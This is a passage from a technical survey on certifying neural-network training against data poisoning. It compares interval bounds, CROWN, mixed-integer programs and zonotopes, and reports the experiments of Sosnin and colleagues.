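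Interval versions of matrix operations take at most about four times as much computation as the ordinary ones. Sosnin and colleagues found that training with them typically took less than twice as long as standard training.

The program can also bound the outputs with CROWN, a method that carries linear bounds backwards from the output to the input. Sosnin and colleagues extended CROWN to uncertain weights, but its bounds are not always tighter than those from plain intervals. One reason is that the width of a product of interval matrices depends on the order of multiplication.

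Suppose an uncertain input $x$ in $[-1,1]$ feeds two neurons with weight 1, and the output is the difference between them. Interval propagation treats the neurons' ranges as unrelated and bounds the output by $[-2,2]$. CROWN combines the weights first, finds that they cancel, and gives exactly 0. In a second network, two known inputs, 1 and −1, feed one neuron with weights of 1, and the result is multiplied by an uncertain weight in $[-1,1]$. Interval propagation starts from the inputs, which cancel, and gives exactly 0. CROWN first multiplies the uncertain weight by each known weight, treats the products as unrelated, and gives $[-2,2]$.

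In experiments by Sosnin and colleagues, CROWN was better for deeper networks and intervals were better for some shallow, wide ones. Except in the experiment that compares the two methods, the researchers compute both bounds and keep the tighter one for each parameter.

Intervals also make it easy to handle an attacker who may alter any $n$ records. Suppose that a batch of four records has the gradients 0.4, 0.1, −0.2 and −0.3 for some parameter, which average 0, and that the attacker may replace one record with anything. The program must first clip every gradient, here to ±0.5, because the replacement could otherwise shift the average by any amount. The average is then at most 0.2, if the attacker replaces −0.3 with 0.5, and at least −0.225, if the attacker replaces 0.4 with −0.5. With 400 records in the same proportions and still only one replaced, the range shrinks to between −0.00225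 and 0.002, so large batches give much tighter bounds.

This calculation is fast and does not enumerate every choice of $n$ records. However, it chooses the records separately for each parameter, whereas a real attacker has to alter the same records for all of them. It also allows $n$ altered records in every batch, so the bounds hold when $n$ records are altered in the whole dataset but are looser than necessary.

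To certify a prediction, the program bounds the logits over all the weights in the final intervals. If the lower bound for one class is above the upper bounds for all the others, every possible model predicts that class. The *certified accuracy* is the share of test inputs for which the bounds prove this and the predicted class is correct. It is a lower bound on the accuracy of any model that the attacker could produce. The guarantee covers only one training run and its altered versions, because it assumes that the initial weights, the order of the records and settings such as the learning rate are fixed.

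### Intervals that never shrink

Keeping only intervals makes the bounds very loose when training takes many steps. Suppose one parameter is offset from its optimum by $w$, its gradient is $hw$, and the learning rate $\eta$ satisfies $\eta h = 0.1$. Each gradient step replaces $w$ with $w - 0.1w = 0.9w$, so after 100 steps the true range is about 0.003% of its original width. The interval update ignores the gradient's dependence on $w$. If $w$ lies within $\pm r$, the update subtracts a quantity within $\pm 0.1r$ and gives the range $\pm 1.1r$, so after 100 steps the interval is about 13,800 times its original width.

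The same thing happens if the weight starts at a known value and the data add a new error of $\pm c$ at every step. The true range stays within $\pm 10c$, but the interval reaches about $\pm 138{,}000c$ after 100 steps.

Rewriting the step as $0.9w$ would stop this growth, as in the one-record example, but backpropagation in a network does not produce the gradient in that form. The update rule in fact prevents every interval from shrinking, whatever the model, because the new width is

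$$\theta_U' - \theta_L' = (\theta_U - \theta_L) + \eta(\Delta_U - \Delta_L)$$

and the last term is never negative. The intervals stop growing only if the bounds on the gradient have no width at all. The method therefore cannot normally reach an abstract fixed point and has to rely on stopping after finitely many steps.

As with boxing, a smaller learning rate does not help much. In the example, the interval nearly doubles each time gradient descent halves the distance to the optimum. The growth is worse when parameters converge at different speeds. If another parameter has $\eta h = 0.01$, reducing its distance to the optimum a hundredfold takes about 460 steps, and by then the first parameter's interval has grown by a factor of about $10^{19}$.

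These calculations agree with the limits that Sosnin and colleagues describe. Useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual. In their experiments, a higher learning rate made the bounds deteriorate faster, and wider or deeper networks had weaker guarantees.

### What the intervals certify

Despite this growth, the method gives useful results in some realistic settings. Sosnin and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons on household electricity data, using batches of 10,000 records and a learning rate of 0.02. Their bounds on the mean squared error remained informative even when the attacker could alter all 10,000 records within the assumed limits.

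The experiments with larger networks train only part of the network. One uses retinal scans and a network with two convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in an image, followed by a dense layer of 100 neurons. Pre-training first makes the network robust to small changes in its inputs. Then only the dense layer learns from a new class of scans that an attacker may have corrupted. Each batch has 6,000 scans, half of them from the new class. The certified accuracy falls to the accuracy of the pre-trained model when about 600 labels per batch, or 20% of the new class, may be wrong. Beyond that point, the bound no longer guarantees that the additional training improves the model.

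Another experiment fine-tunes a network that predicts steering angles from road images. It again trains only the dense layers, which have 100, 50 and 10 neurons. Fine-tuning improves the predictions under difficult lighting, but the certified error rises quickly as the attacker is allowed to change the labels by larger amounts.

Sosnin and colleagues compare their interval method with two other methods for flipped labels, using MNIST images of handwritten digits with features reduced to 32 dimensions. Their method certifies more than randomised smoothing, a method for linear models, only when few labels are flipped. It never does better than Deep Partition Aggregation, which trains many models on separate parts of the data and combines their predictions. However, Deep Partition Aggregation used 3,000 models and took about 20 hours, while the interval bounds took a few seconds. Deep Partition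 Aggregation also cannot certify an ordinary training run, because it changes the training procedure.

To see how loose the intervals are, Sosnin and colleagues simulated attacks on the electricity model. The attacked parameters stayed close to those of the clean run, but the computed intervals were much wider. Stronger attacks might have moved the parameters further, so this gives only an upper estimate of the looseness.

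### Training as one optimisation problem

Exact bounds are available for small models. Sosnin and colleagues write an entire training run as a *mixed-integer program*, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each record has a variable that is 1 if the attacker alters it and 0 otherwise, and the sum of these variables is at most $n$. The weights, activations and gradients at every step are also variables, and the training equations are constraints. A solver then finds the smallest and largest possible final value of each parameter.

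This formulation needs neither linearisation nor order reduction. Products of weights and activations remain as quadratic constraints. For a ReLU whose input $u$ lies between known bounds $\ell$ and $v$ on either side of zero, a variable $a$ equal to 0 or 1 satisfies

$$u \leq z \leq u - \ell(1-a), \qquad 0 \leq z \leq va.$$

If $a = 1$, these constraints make the output $z$ equal to $u$, and if $a = 0$, they make it 0. The derivative is $a$, so its jump needs no enclosure and it stays linked to the activation. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, contains softmax and has no exact encoding of this kind. The method therefore uses the squared error or the *hinge loss*, which is itself a ReLU.

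A small experiment compares this approach with intervals on 128 points in two interlocking half-moons, where an attacker may flip one label. The model has ten parameters and trains for 14 steps. The solver can handle the whole run at once, or a few steps at a time, passing only parameter intervals from one group of steps to the next. The table gives the total width of the final intervals, with run times in brackets.

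| Steps solved together | Interval propagation | Linear program | Exact program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 339.7 (2 s) | 311.3 (66 s) | 198.5 (290 s) |
| 5 | – | 243.7 (86 s) | 52.2 (15 h) |
| 14 (all) | – | 207.7 (157 s) | 15.3 (54 min) |

Solving each step exactly removes less than half of the width. Solving all 14 steps together removes 95%, so most of the excess appears to come from returning to intervals between steps. Part of the gain arises because solving groups separately allows one flipped label in each group, while solving them together allows only one in the whole run. Enumerating all the possible flips confirmed that the bounds for the whole run are exact.

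The exact program took less time for the whole run of 14 steps than for groups of five. This is probably because the whole run starts from known weights, so choosing the flipped label determines everything that follows. A group in the middle of the run starts from intervals, so the solver has many more possibilities to check.

The linear program in the table allows fractional values for the whole-number variables and replaces each product $ab$ with four linear inequalities, called a McCormick envelope. If $a$ and $b$ both lie between −1 and 1, the envelope forces $ab = b$ when $a = 1$, but allows any value from −1 to 1 when $a$ and $b$ are both zero. The product rule of affine arithmetic allows any value from −1 to 1 in both cases. The linear program is therefore tighter at the edges of this range, but a solver has to run for every bound.

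The main obstacle to solving the exact program is its size. The number of integer variables grows with the product of the number of neurons, the batch size and the number of steps. A hidden layer of 50 neurons, with batches of 10,000 records and 100 steps, requires around 50 million. Replacing products with linear inequalities makes each step easier to solve but adds even more variables, because every record then needs its own copy of each product.

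### From exact parameters to exact guarantees

MIBP-Cert, by Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, also encodes training in mixed-integer programs but solves a separate one for each training step. It can keep the products and jumps within a step exact, but it still over-approximates the set of parameters from step to step. According to Sosnin and colleagues, it covers only attackers who can alter every record within fixed limits.

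*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) encodes the attack, the whole training run and the evaluation on test data in a single mixed-integer program. Including the evaluation removes another source of error. Even when every parameter's interval is exact, the box formed by these intervals contains combinations of parameters that no training run produces, so the prediction bounds computed from it are too wide.

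Every feasible solution of the program is a working attack, and the solver also maintains a bound that no attack can exceed. When the best attack found reaches that bound, the result is exact. If the solver runs out of time first, the bound is still sound.

All the reported experiments use a single linear layer and a limit of one hour:

- On the Iris dataset of flower measurements, with 80 training records and four features, an attacker may replace eight records with anything. Training takes 16 steps. This experiment mainly tests ways of speeding up the solver.
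- On a dataset of 320 diabetes patients, an attacker may change 50 labels by up to 0.5. The optimal attack makes the training loss oscillate, so training does not settle.
- On 100 half-moon points with nine features, an attacker may flip labels. The solver proves optimality for up to five flips, but not for six or more.

There are about 3.9 million ways to choose four labels out of 100 and 75 million ways to choose five. Sosnin and colleagues note that retraining on every altered dataset can also prove optimality, but only for very small numbers of flips, such as four or fewer. The solver therefore gets only about one flip further than retraining, and it is still limited to much smaller networks than intervals can handle.

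(For the hinge loss $\max(0,\, 1 - (2y-1)\hat y)$ with output $\hat y$ and label $y$ equal to 0 or 1, the preprint gives the derivative as $-2yh$, where $h$ is 1 if the loss is positive and 0 otherwise. This would give records with label 0 no influence on training. The derivative of the stated loss is $(1-2y)h$.)

Sosnin and colleagues report that existing incomplete methods, including MIBP-Cert and Abstract Gradient Training, certified no test accuracy in these settings. They attribute this to the small datasets, in which each altered record has a large influence. The interval methods still supply the bounds $\ell$ and $v$ that the exact solver needs for each ReLU constraint, and tighter bounds speed up the proof.

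### Where zonotopes could fit

*Abstract Gradient Training* lists intervals, polytopes and mixed-integer sets as ways to represent the possible parameters. A polytope can record relations between parameters, but finding each of its faces means solving an optimisation problem. Zonotopes are polytopes with a special structure, and the framework does not list them separately. In the 2024 paper, Sosnin and colleagues say they hope that more expressive representations will give tighter bounds.

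The half-moons experiment suggests that keeping relations between steps could improve precision a lot, and zonotopes can keep these relations without a solver. For a whole network, the jump in the ReLU derivative and the size of the generator matrix would still be problems. Zonotopes are easier to use when training changes only the last linear layer, as often happens when an analyst adapts an existing network to a new task. With a squared loss and ridge regularisation, this training is ridge regression on the outputs of the fixed layers. For 1,000 such outputs and one prediction, a square generator matrix takes only 4 MB.

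If only the labels are uncertain, the affine forms are exact and can also bound the effect of an attacker who may alter any $n$ labels. For a prediction $c + \sum_i a_i\varepsilon_i$, where $\varepsilon_i = 0$ means that label $i$ is unaltered, the attacker can change the value by at most the sum of the $n$ largest $|a_i|$. If the inputs are uncertain too, the program can first pass them through the fixed layers as zonotopes, as in set-based training, and then apply Zorro to the last layer. The fresh symbols would still have to cover all the records the attacker could have altered, so the bounds would be looser when $n$ is much smaller than the number of records.
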